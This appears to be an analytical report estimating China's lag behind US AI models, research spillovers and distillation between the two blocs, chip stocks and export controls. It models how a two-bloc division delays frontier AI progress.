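Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and works out how long ago the leading American model last scored about the same or lower. In data up to late 2025, the lag has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, with a mean of 7. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, then 14 months old.

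Epoch AI more recently compared *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares the same two groups on 17 benchmarks by counting the months between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open one.

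Two governments also test Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks in five areas, Hong reports for Digital Today. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyberattack skills of leading open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Epoch AI has since published its own cyber comparison, listed on its *Open-weight models* page.

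| Test | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, US and China | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI, general index, closed and open | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI, cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4–6 |
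| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8–10 |

The four-month figure comes from a generous test, in which Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher outright, the same data give a lag of six months. The average gap in these data is 8 index points, or about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the frontier since September 2024.

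Part of the disagreement is over which model to count from. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag was eight months if counted from GPT-5 and five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro.

Some comparisons suggest that hardly any lag is left. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website). But Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models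 at 2.7% in the spring of 2026 (Caixin Global, *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds*, 2026). Converting such a percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same test are rising, and on an easy test even a large lag produces a small gap.

An independent calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows that a short lag in time can coincide with a large gap in scores. In June 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. In those months, Claude Fable 5 had raised the frontier to 60.

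### What the benchmarks miss

The lag on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret, is almost twice the lag on public ones. The most likely reason is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on public questions or very similar ones. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low. But private benchmarks can overstate the lag, because testers often protect the questions by running Chinese models through third-party hosts, which sometimes run them badly.

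Research is also more like a long project than a benchmark question. On short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 equaled the best models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it only matched a model that was almost seven months old. AISI ran fewer of these long tests and considers them weaker evidence.

Kimi K3's results also get worse on harder work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI from July 2026. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. In a test with 41 real software vulnerabilities, the best closed models ran code of their own choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. These results measure the gap in performance on a single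 date, not how long Kimi K3 takes to catch up, and they cover only cybersecurity. But solving a long technical problem without help is closer to what an AI researcher does than answering exam questions is.

On the other hand, SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the newest Chinese models have become more useful in practice. It says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The lag could still be constant or even growing, because a model can become good enough for a job while better models exist.

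Benchmarks test one copy of a released model, which is probably their largest limitation for the two-bloc model. American companies do not always release their most capable models, and can use unreleased ones for their own research. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies a bloc can run, so two blocs with equal scores but very different numbers of chips could do very different amounts of research.

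### How American advances reach China

Laboratories can often reproduce an advance from little public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design, but within seven months it built a system that scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without publishing how it was made. DeepSeek's R1 matched its scores on several benchmarks 4.3 months later.

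Companies that copy their rivals' methods still need chips. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that, despite spillovers, they still have to work out what succeeds. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need months to train a model with it.

The training compute of two models in Epoch AI's data suggests that something more than ordinary imitation is helping China. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much, although that estimate is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5 and appeared less than six months after it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of between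 six and seven unexplained. Moonshot's own algorithms might be better than OpenAI's, the benchmarks might overstate Kimi's ability, or Moonshot might have learned from the outputs of stronger models.

Sending many questions to a stronger model and training your own model on the answers is usually called *distillation*. In the stricter, original sense, the student model also learns the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI converts into perhaps 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words. About 4 billion tokens were enough for DeepSeek to distill R1 into smaller models.

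On one set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, while two of those smaller models distilled from it scored 72.6% (32 billion parameters) and 28.9% (1.5 billion). Distillation reduced the computation needed several-fold on a science test and several hundred-fold or more on some mathematics, so a single benchmark is a poor guide to the saving. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A reduction of that size would account for most of the unexplained saving in Kimi K2.5, though it doesn't show that Moonshot achieved the saving through distillation.

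The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits. A distilled model learns from another model's outputs, and companies that sell access to their models block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of such help. The test conditions make this explanation more plausible, because AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards, whereas a Chinese developer buying access would have had them on.

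Distillation also makes σC harder to interpret. It gives China a better model without teaching Chinese engineers how to build the teacher model, so the shorter lag overstates how much research has passed between the blocs. When China loses access to the teacher model's outputs, it keeps the models it has already trained but loses this help with the next ones.

Theft is harder to assess, because both thieves and victims have little reason to disclose it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, and had broken into a few. The case is evidence that such groups can attempt intrusions on this scale, but it is not evidence that they have taken model weights or training methods.

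### Whether American laboratories use Chinese methods

Research can flow easily in the other direction because Chinese laboratories publish so much. DeepSeek, for example, has described several ways to save computation. Its *multi-head latent attention* stores a compressed version of what a model has computed about earlier text, so long texts need less memory. DeepSeek also refined the *mixture-of-experts* design, in which a model uses only a few of its many parts for each token. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, its *group relative policy optimisation* has the model answer the same question several times and rewards answers that score above the group's average. This removes the need for a second model to predict the scores.

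Some Western developers have adopted these methods openly. The French company Mistral, for instance, used a version of group relative policy optimisation to train its Magistral reasoning models in 2025. But Mistral is not at the frontier, and the laboratories that are say little about how they train their models. The architecture of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is public and doesn't include multi-head latent attention, but OpenAI's larger closed models may use it. Epoch AI mentions hearing suggestions of distillation in the reverse direction, in which Anthropic might have trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but doesn't treat them as established.

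σU depends on how much later an American laboratory would have made the same progress without the Chinese publication, which nobody outside the laboratory can observe. Even proof that the laboratory uses a method like DeepSeek's would not determine σU, because the laboratory might have discovered the method earlier and kept it secret, or might have been a month away from discovering it.

The broadest evidence comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which traced references to Chinese and American language models in scientific papers, patents and code repositories. American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies also refer to these models, but somewhat more to American ones. Chinese models are almost absent from US patents. Jin and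 colleagues attribute this to legal review, procurement rules and companies' choices about what to disclose, and think patents understate how much American firms use Chinese models.

These counts measure attention to models rather than use of methods. A paper may mention Alibaba's Qwen only because Qwen is free to download and convenient for an experiment. That still helps American research a little, since the experiment might otherwise have cost more or not happened, but it doesn't show that the next frontier model will contain a Chinese idea. The study makes a σU of zero hard to defend but does little to narrow the range above zero.

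Newcomers learned from DeepSeek quickly, which suggests that other companies can use what it publishes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), observes that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get close to the best open models, and that some started after DeepSeek's success. American laboratories have larger staffs and far more chips, so they could presumably absorb the same material faster, though it is less clear how much of it would be new to them.

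Epoch AI argues that much of the research done in Chinese laboratories would not be useful to American ones. In its view, the most notable advances, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Some innovations save more computation the larger the training run is, and a laboratory with few chips is less able to find them. The work Chinese laboratories do to reproduce American results is also of no use to the Americans.

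Still, Chinese research will probably differ from American research, because chips are scarcer in China and an untested algorithm that fails there wastes less computation than it would in a much larger American run. Jin and colleagues find that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted relatively towards compressing models and making them more efficient to fine-tune and run. Some of this work is mainly useful on phones or small servers, but a more efficient way to run models would also let an American laboratory run more AI researchers on its chips.

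People carry knowledge too, probably more of it to the United States than to China. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even adjusted for purchasing power. According to Epoch AI, the large majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. When they move, the US-aligned bloc gains both what they know and their future research. Their future research raises the American share of research, s, so including it in the spillover as well would count it twice.

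### Restrictions on access to models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, from its Mythos and Fable lines. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The department partly eased the requirement that month by authorising release to specific trusted partners, according to a legal update by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

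A restriction like this directly hinders distillation, because a developer cannot train on the outputs of a model it cannot query. It does much less to stop ideas from spreading through papers, through staff or through the knowledge that something is possible. It could also slow the leader, because a ban on access for foreign nationals, taken literally, covers many of the people who do AI research in American laboratories and universities.

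How much a single restriction lengthens the lag depends on which other routes to a comparable model remain open. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models theft, leaks, distillation, resold access, independent development and foreign releases as separate routes. Each has its own annual success rate, and these add up to the total rate. If the average wait is seven months and distillation accounts for a third of the total rate, ending distillation would raise the average wait to ten and a half months. Commey assumes the routes are independent, but a real laboratory combines them, so closing one might also make the others less productive.

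American developers have closed other routes themselves. Meta used to release its best models as open weights, but by spring 2026 it was preparing to launch its next generation closed and promising open versions later. Chinese engineers can learn much less by querying a model than by examining its weights.

Chinese policy favours openness, and President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026. American export controls may have encouraged this openness. Jin and colleagues found that, around major US policy announcements, developers copied Chinese language-model repositories for further work an average of 0.143 more times per repository per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The timing doesn't prove that the announcements caused the increase. If they did, restricting China's chips reduced the amount of Chinese research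 but made a larger share of it available to American laboratories.

This openness could end quickly. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, while releasing most of the others. A Chinese company that took the lead, or found a method its American rivals lacked, would have more reason to keep its work secret. The US government could also discourage American companies from using Chinese models. Either change would lower σU and reduce China's contribution to frontier speed, even if China's chip stock kept growing.

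### Two explanations for a steady lag

Since 2023, China's lag has varied around seven months without growing or shrinking for long. This stability does not show whether ideas flow freely between the blocs. If Chinese laboratories copy each American advance after a fixed delay, the lag stays constant however fast the frontier moves. It also stays constant if the two blocs learn nothing from each other and progress at the same speed, because China then never makes up the original head start. Epoch AI leans towards an explanation of this second kind, guessing that the capability gap has been stable because the compute gap has been.

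The research equation can be used to check whether the blocs could have been completely isolated from each other. Suppose that the US-aligned bloc does three quarters of the world's research, that research input grows by 25% a year, and that the blocs were level in October 2022 and have exchanged nothing since. By October 2026, China's software would be about 26 months behind. To be only seven months behind, China would need to do about 44% of the research. If it has a tenth of the chips, and chips and people are weighted equally, it would need about 85% of the world's AI researchers to do that much. Even the AI Futures Project's most generous assumption, that China has four times as many researchers as the United States, gives it only 80%. Complete isolation is therefore an unlikely explanation, though not an impossible one.

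A sudden change in the leader's speed, like the one in September 2024, distinguishes the explanations better than a steady period does. Since then, reasoning models have raised the frontier by 14 index points a year, while models without reasoning have improved by only 6. If the idea had not spread to China, Chinese models would have fallen behind by another 8 points a year, or about 13 by May 2026. The average gap in early 2026 was only 8 points in total, so China clearly acquired the idea. DeepSeek could have been developing it anyway, but R1 and several other reasoning models came out within months of o1, which makes imitation more likely.

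The next useful test would be a large advance that American laboratories keep from customers and say little about. If China matched it after the usual seven months, its own research would better explain the steady lag. If the lag grew by roughly the time the advance stayed hidden, Chinese progress must depend on access to American models or information about them. The cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI counts among the largest jumps it has seen, might provide such a test, although neither was a complete secret.

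The compute gap would take longer to show up in the lag. At the central growth rates, the ratio of American to Chinese chips rises by about 40% a year. If training runs follow the chip stocks and the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, this adds less than two months to the lag each year. Measured lags have ranged from 4 to 14 months, so an increase that small would be undetectable for some time.

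None of these tests reveals σU, because evaluators measure China's lag against American models that already incorporate whatever American laboratories have learned from China. Estimating σU from outside would require seeing the frontier slow down after Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, and ruling out every other cause of the slowdown.

### A range for σ in each direction

The following values are judgements informed by the evidence, not calculations from it. The lag formula gives a starting point for σC. If the US-aligned bloc does three quarters of the research, research input grows 25% a year and σU is 0.3, a software lag of 4 to 10 months implies a σC between about 0.55 and 0.7. If growing compute for experiments raises research input by 60% a year instead, the same lags imply a σC between about 0.35 and 0.55.

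These numbers could be adjusted in either direction. Some of China's lag comes from smaller training runs, so its software must be closer to the American level than its models are, which suggests a higher σC. But distillation shortens the lag without transferring much research, and the formula gives the lag that the blocs would eventually reach, while the current lag may still be growing. Both of these points suggest a lower σC. A range of 0.4 to 0.8 seems defensible, with 0.6 as the central value.

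We can estimate σU only by multiplying guesses. If 80% of Chinese research becomes available to American laboratories in time to help, and 40% of that is new and useful to them, σU is about 0.3. If only 50% becomes available in time and 20% of that is new and useful, σU is 0.1. The high value of 0.6 requires nearly all Chinese research to become available in time and two thirds of it to be new and useful. That is hard to reconcile with how much Chinese research reproduces American work, but it is possible if efficient algorithms turn out to matter more than large experiments.

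| Spillover | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| σC, from the US-aligned bloc to China | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| σU, from China to the US-aligned bloc | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

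## The two-bloc calculation with measured values

Using central estimates of chips, growth rates and spillovers, the division into two blocs delays frontier progress by about two months over two years. This figure and the other results below were calculated for this report unless a source is named.

The calculation compares the divided world with a pooled one, in which every researcher can use every chip and every discovery. In the divided case, the world is pooled until the end of 2026 and then splits. The real division has built up since 2022, so the results estimate how much the division slows progress rather than forecast a sudden change.

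### Inputs

The US-aligned bloc starts with 90% of the chips. Its stock grows 2.7-fold a year and China's grows 1.9-fold. The division of researchers is a guess, half in each bloc. If chips and people count equally, as in Davidson and Houlden's central case, each bloc's research input as a fraction of the pooled world's is

US-aligned bloc: √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67

China: √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22

These add up to 0.89 instead of 1 because China's researchers have too few chips. The US-aligned bloc does three quarters of the research that takes place.

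Human research effort grows by about 25% a year and computation for experiments by about 96%, so total research input grows by roughly 60%. Software efficiency has been tripling each year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. If that is the steady rate, it equals λ × r × 60%. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, r is 1.10 ÷ (0.6 × 0.6), or 3.05, which is within Davidson's range of 0.8 to 5.

### The four cases

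With partial spillover, the US-aligned bloc can use 30% of Chinese research, so its effective research input is 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.74. Raising this to the power of 0.6 gives 0.83. Software growth therefore falls from 110% to 92% a year just after the split.

Over two years, research input raised to the power λ grows in the pooled world from 1 to e^(0.6 × 0.6 × 2) = 2.05. The US-aligned bloc gets 83% of that increase, reaching 1.88. The ratio of 1.88 to 2.05, raised to the power r, is 0.76, so the bloc's software is 24% less efficient than the pooled world's.

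Physical computation adds a smaller loss. This assumes that the largest run has reached its ceiling and so uses the same fraction of the accessible chips in every case. The US-aligned share of the chips rises from 90% to 95% in two years, which leaves the bloc's largest run 5% smaller than the pooled world's. Multiplying 0.76 by 0.95 gives 0.72 of the pooled world's effective compute. By then the bloc's effective compute is growing by 199% a year, so it needs another ln(1/0.72) ÷ 1.99 = 0.16 years, or two months, to reach the same level.

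| Case | Effective research input | Delay in reaching the pooled world's two-year level | Software growth just after the split | Software growth two years later | Extra length of the phase in which AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled world | 1 | none | 110% a year | 110% a year | none |
| Divided chips, shared research (σU = 1) | 0.89 | 1 month | 103% | 106% | none |
| Divided chips, partial spillover (σU = 0.3) | 0.74 | 2 months | 92% | 100% | 4–7% |
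| Full isolation (σU = 0) | 0.67 | 2.5 months | 86% | 97% | 7% |

Almost half of the delay with partial spillover would remain even if the blocs shared every discovery, because the training run would still be smaller and Chinese researchers would still discover less than they would with American chips.

With partial spillover, frontier speed is 191% a year just after the split, 7% slower than the pooled world's 206%. After two years it is 4% slower. The delay keeps growing for a while because the software shortfall has not reached its full size. If the research shares stay the same, the delay eventually reaches about three months with partial spillover and about four months in isolation.

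These delays are much shorter than the 14-month delay in the earlier example, where an isolated bloc had three quarters of the research. That example counted only software progress, and only human effort as research input. Including computation for experiments makes research input grow faster, so the bloc makes up lost research sooner. Growth in physical computation also offsets part of the missing software progress.

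The last column of the table assumes a fixed stock of chips and uses the earlier factor s^(−λ). For an isolated bloc with 90% of the chips, the factor is 0.9^(−0.6), so a phase that would last one year in a pooled world takes 7% longer, or about three and a half weeks. Partial spillover reduces the delay to 4% at first, but this benefit fades if Chinese software falls behind. With full sharing, AI researchers in both blocs run on the same software and contribute to the same knowledge, so there is no delay.

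### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the partial-spillover case and its two-month delay. When λ changes, r changes too, so that software growth before the split still matches the measured rate. When r changes, the growth rate still starts at 110% and differs only later.

| Input | Values tried | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| US-aligned share of researchers | 0.67 / 0.2 | 1.3 / 4.0 |
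| Parallelisation exponent, λ | 0.2 / 1 | 1.0 / 2.6 |
| US-aligned share of chips, s | 0.95 / 0.72 | 1.8 / 2.9 |
| Spillover to the US-aligned bloc, σU | 0.6 / 0.1 | 1.5 / 2.3 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.8 / 5 | 1.4 / 2.1 |
| Ceiling on the largest run | not binding | 1.4 |
| Growth of China's stock, gC | 1.3-fold / 2.6-fold a year | 1.8 / 2.2 |

The answer depends most on how researchers are divided between the blocs, which is also the least well measured input. The four-month delay is based on the AI Futures Project's most generous assumption, that China has four times as many researchers. The next most important input is λ, followed by s.

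When AI does the research, chip share matters most. An isolated bloc with 72% of the chips would take 22% longer than a pooled world, and one with 95% would take 3% longer. Raising λ from 0.2 to 1 increases the extra time from 2% to 11%.

The evidence about China's growth rate is mixed, but the rate barely affects the two-year delay. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that shipments of AI accelerators in China will rise 19% in 2026 while shipments of graphics processors fall 9%. Both figures count chips regardless of their power, so they don't measure growth in compute.

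The ceiling probably does not limit runs yet. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the 81,000 H100e that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. That is roughly 1.2 million H100e, a little over 2% of the world's stock. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is 3.3-fold growth a year, faster than the growth of the stock. Developers therefore still have room to enlarge their runs, so 1.4 months is a better estimate than 2.0 for the next year or two.

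If every input takes its least favourable value, the delay is about eight months. This assumes that China and the third countries do more than half of the world's research, that the US-aligned bloc can use hardly any of it, and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Few people would defend all of these assumptions together.

### Compared with the models' own uncertainty

In the central case, the frontier after two years has 1.4 times less effective compute than it would in a pooled world. Takeoff forecasts already contain much larger uncertainties. Open Philanthropy's published best guess is that full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as partial automation, but the factor could plausibly be anything from 10 to 100 million.

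Once runs reach their ceiling, the pooled world's growth rate is about 209% a year. At that rate, those two extremes are 7.7 years apart, before any speed-up from automation. The training requirement is equally uncertain. Lowering it from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, as the 2025 re-estimate did, shortens the timeline by about four years at the same rate. The two-month correction is much smaller than either figure.

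Returns to research matter even more once AI does the research. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with their central λ and equal weights for labour and computation, each doubling of software takes 2^[0.3 × (1/r − 1)] times as long as the one before. (Here r is their adjusted version, with a median of 1.2.) If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 8.6 months at the median, 5.6 months at the top of the range (r = 3.6) and almost five years at the bottom (r = 0.4). Isolating a bloc that has 90% of the chips adds about 17 days to the median figure.

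Better estimates of training requirements and returns to research would therefore improve a takeoff forecast more than dividing the model into blocs would. The division matters more for studying the gap between the blocs, and it would matter a great deal if China's compute stock began to grow faster than the American one.

### If China's stock grows faster

On the central growth rates, China never overtakes. When its stock does grow faster,

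years until China overtakes = ln(US-aligned stock ÷ Chinese stock) ÷ (gC − gU)

with both growth rates continuous. Combining the highest measured estimate for China (2.6-fold a year) with the lowest for the US-aligned bloc (2.1-fold) gives ln 9 ÷ 0.214, or a little over ten years. China would overtake in 2037.

China would overtake earlier only if its stock grew faster than it has so far. Suppose the central rates hold until the end of 2028, when the US-aligned stock is 18 times as large as China's, and that China's stock then grows 3.5-fold a year while the US-aligned stock grows 2.1-fold. The 3.5-fold rate is how fast Huawei's output would rise between 2028 and 2030 on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions. China would overtake in late 2034, 5.7 years after the end of 2028.

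This scenario is unlikely, because China's stock would have to grow about 1,200-fold in less than six years and the US-aligned stock would reach about 440 times today's world total. A slowdown in US-aligned growth is a more plausible way for China to overtake. Epoch AI found that growth in the computing capacity added each quarter has dropped from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024, with weak signs of a further slowdown. If an electricity shortage held US-aligned growth to 1.3-fold a year after 2028 while China kept growing 1.9-fold, China would overtake in 2036.

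Smuggling would not bring the date forward much. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply to it that year. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

A larger stock does not give China the frontier if its software is worse. When the two stocks are equal and both blocs devote the same fraction to their largest run, the bloc with better software has more effective compute. The extra wait is

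years from larger stock to frontier = software growth × software lag ÷ (gC − gU)

Suppose software still grows threefold a year and China's software is six months behind. China then needs 1.7 times as many chips as the US-aligned bloc to match that bloc's best model. In the 2034 scenario, where the growth rates differ by 0.51, reaching that ratio takes another 13 months. If the software lag is one year, China needs three times as many chips, which takes just over two years.

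China's software might catch up before then. With equal numbers of chips and researchers, the blocs do equal amounts of research, and the central spillovers (σC = 0.6, σU = 0.3) would even put China's software four months ahead in the long run. But those spillovers apply when China saves effort by following, and it saves less as it catches up.

The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power and is about six and a half months ahead, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would mean a 13-month lead without distillation, Heffernan reports. This implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, close to the 12-fold rate measured for the frontier. Distillation therefore seems to halve the lead, which is equivalent to a fourfold increase in China's training compute.

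ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates 13 to 14 months without help from the leader. It compares the Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Besides distillation, they benefit from efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and from training environments and datasets that have become cheaper.

China's chips would also have to be available to a single training run. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Inner Mongolia site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. If the capacity of the largest site elsewhere keeps doubling every seven months, the Huawei site will fall from 7% of that capacity to about 3%. Other Chinese sites may grow faster, but chips spread over many small data centres are harder to use for one run.

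Until the frontier moves to China, its growth depends on the US-aligned chip stock, and a model based on world totals overestimates that growth. When the two blocs' stocks are equal in the 2034 scenario, the world total is growing by about 100% a year, but the chips available for the most advanced model are growing by only 74%. After the frontier moves, those chips grow by 125% a year, and a model based on world totals underestimates the frontier's growth.

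### Firms, chip quality and policy

In the equations, one developer can use all of a bloc's chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. If they had equal amounts, each held about 8% of the world's stock. One of them would gain about a year of progress if it could use the US-aligned bloc's whole stock instead. Separate companies would probably exist in a pooled world too, so this one-year gap is not part of the two-bloc delay. But if a company's own holdings limit its largest training run, losing access to China's chips doesn't make that run smaller, and only the research part of the delay remains.

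H100e ratings probably overstate China's computing power, because the software for its own chips is weaker. This matters more now that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China by rated performance, according to Epoch AI. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. If China's chips were only half as useful as rated, the frontier's delay would hardly change, because China's share is already small, but in the 2034 scenario China would need another 16 months to overtake.

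Constant growth rates also leave out sudden disruptions. Epoch AI estimates from the trade links between industries that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A crisis over Taiwan could reduce both growth rates at once, by different amounts.

Governments and companies can also slow the frontier deliberately. If American developers gave up half of their training compute, they would lose about four months of progress, twice the central two-bloc delay. ChinaTalk argues that such a policy would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies would have fewer advances to follow. If American companies kept developing new models but delayed releasing them by six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

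Such decisions depend partly on the gap between the blocs, which the equations ignore. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. If American leaders speed up whenever China seems close, Chinese chips can accelerate the frontier even if no ideas cross between the blocs.

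Export policy reacts similarly. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models, and doubts whether the department will enforce the rule.

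Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter rules on chips and distillation could increase China's lag from 3–6 months to about 9. The direct effect on the frontier would be small. In the central case, removing a fifth of China's chips delays the US-aligned bloc by one or two days, because the bloc loses only a little of the research that reaches it. If Chinese laboratories responded by publishing less, and σU fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the delay would grow by about ten days.
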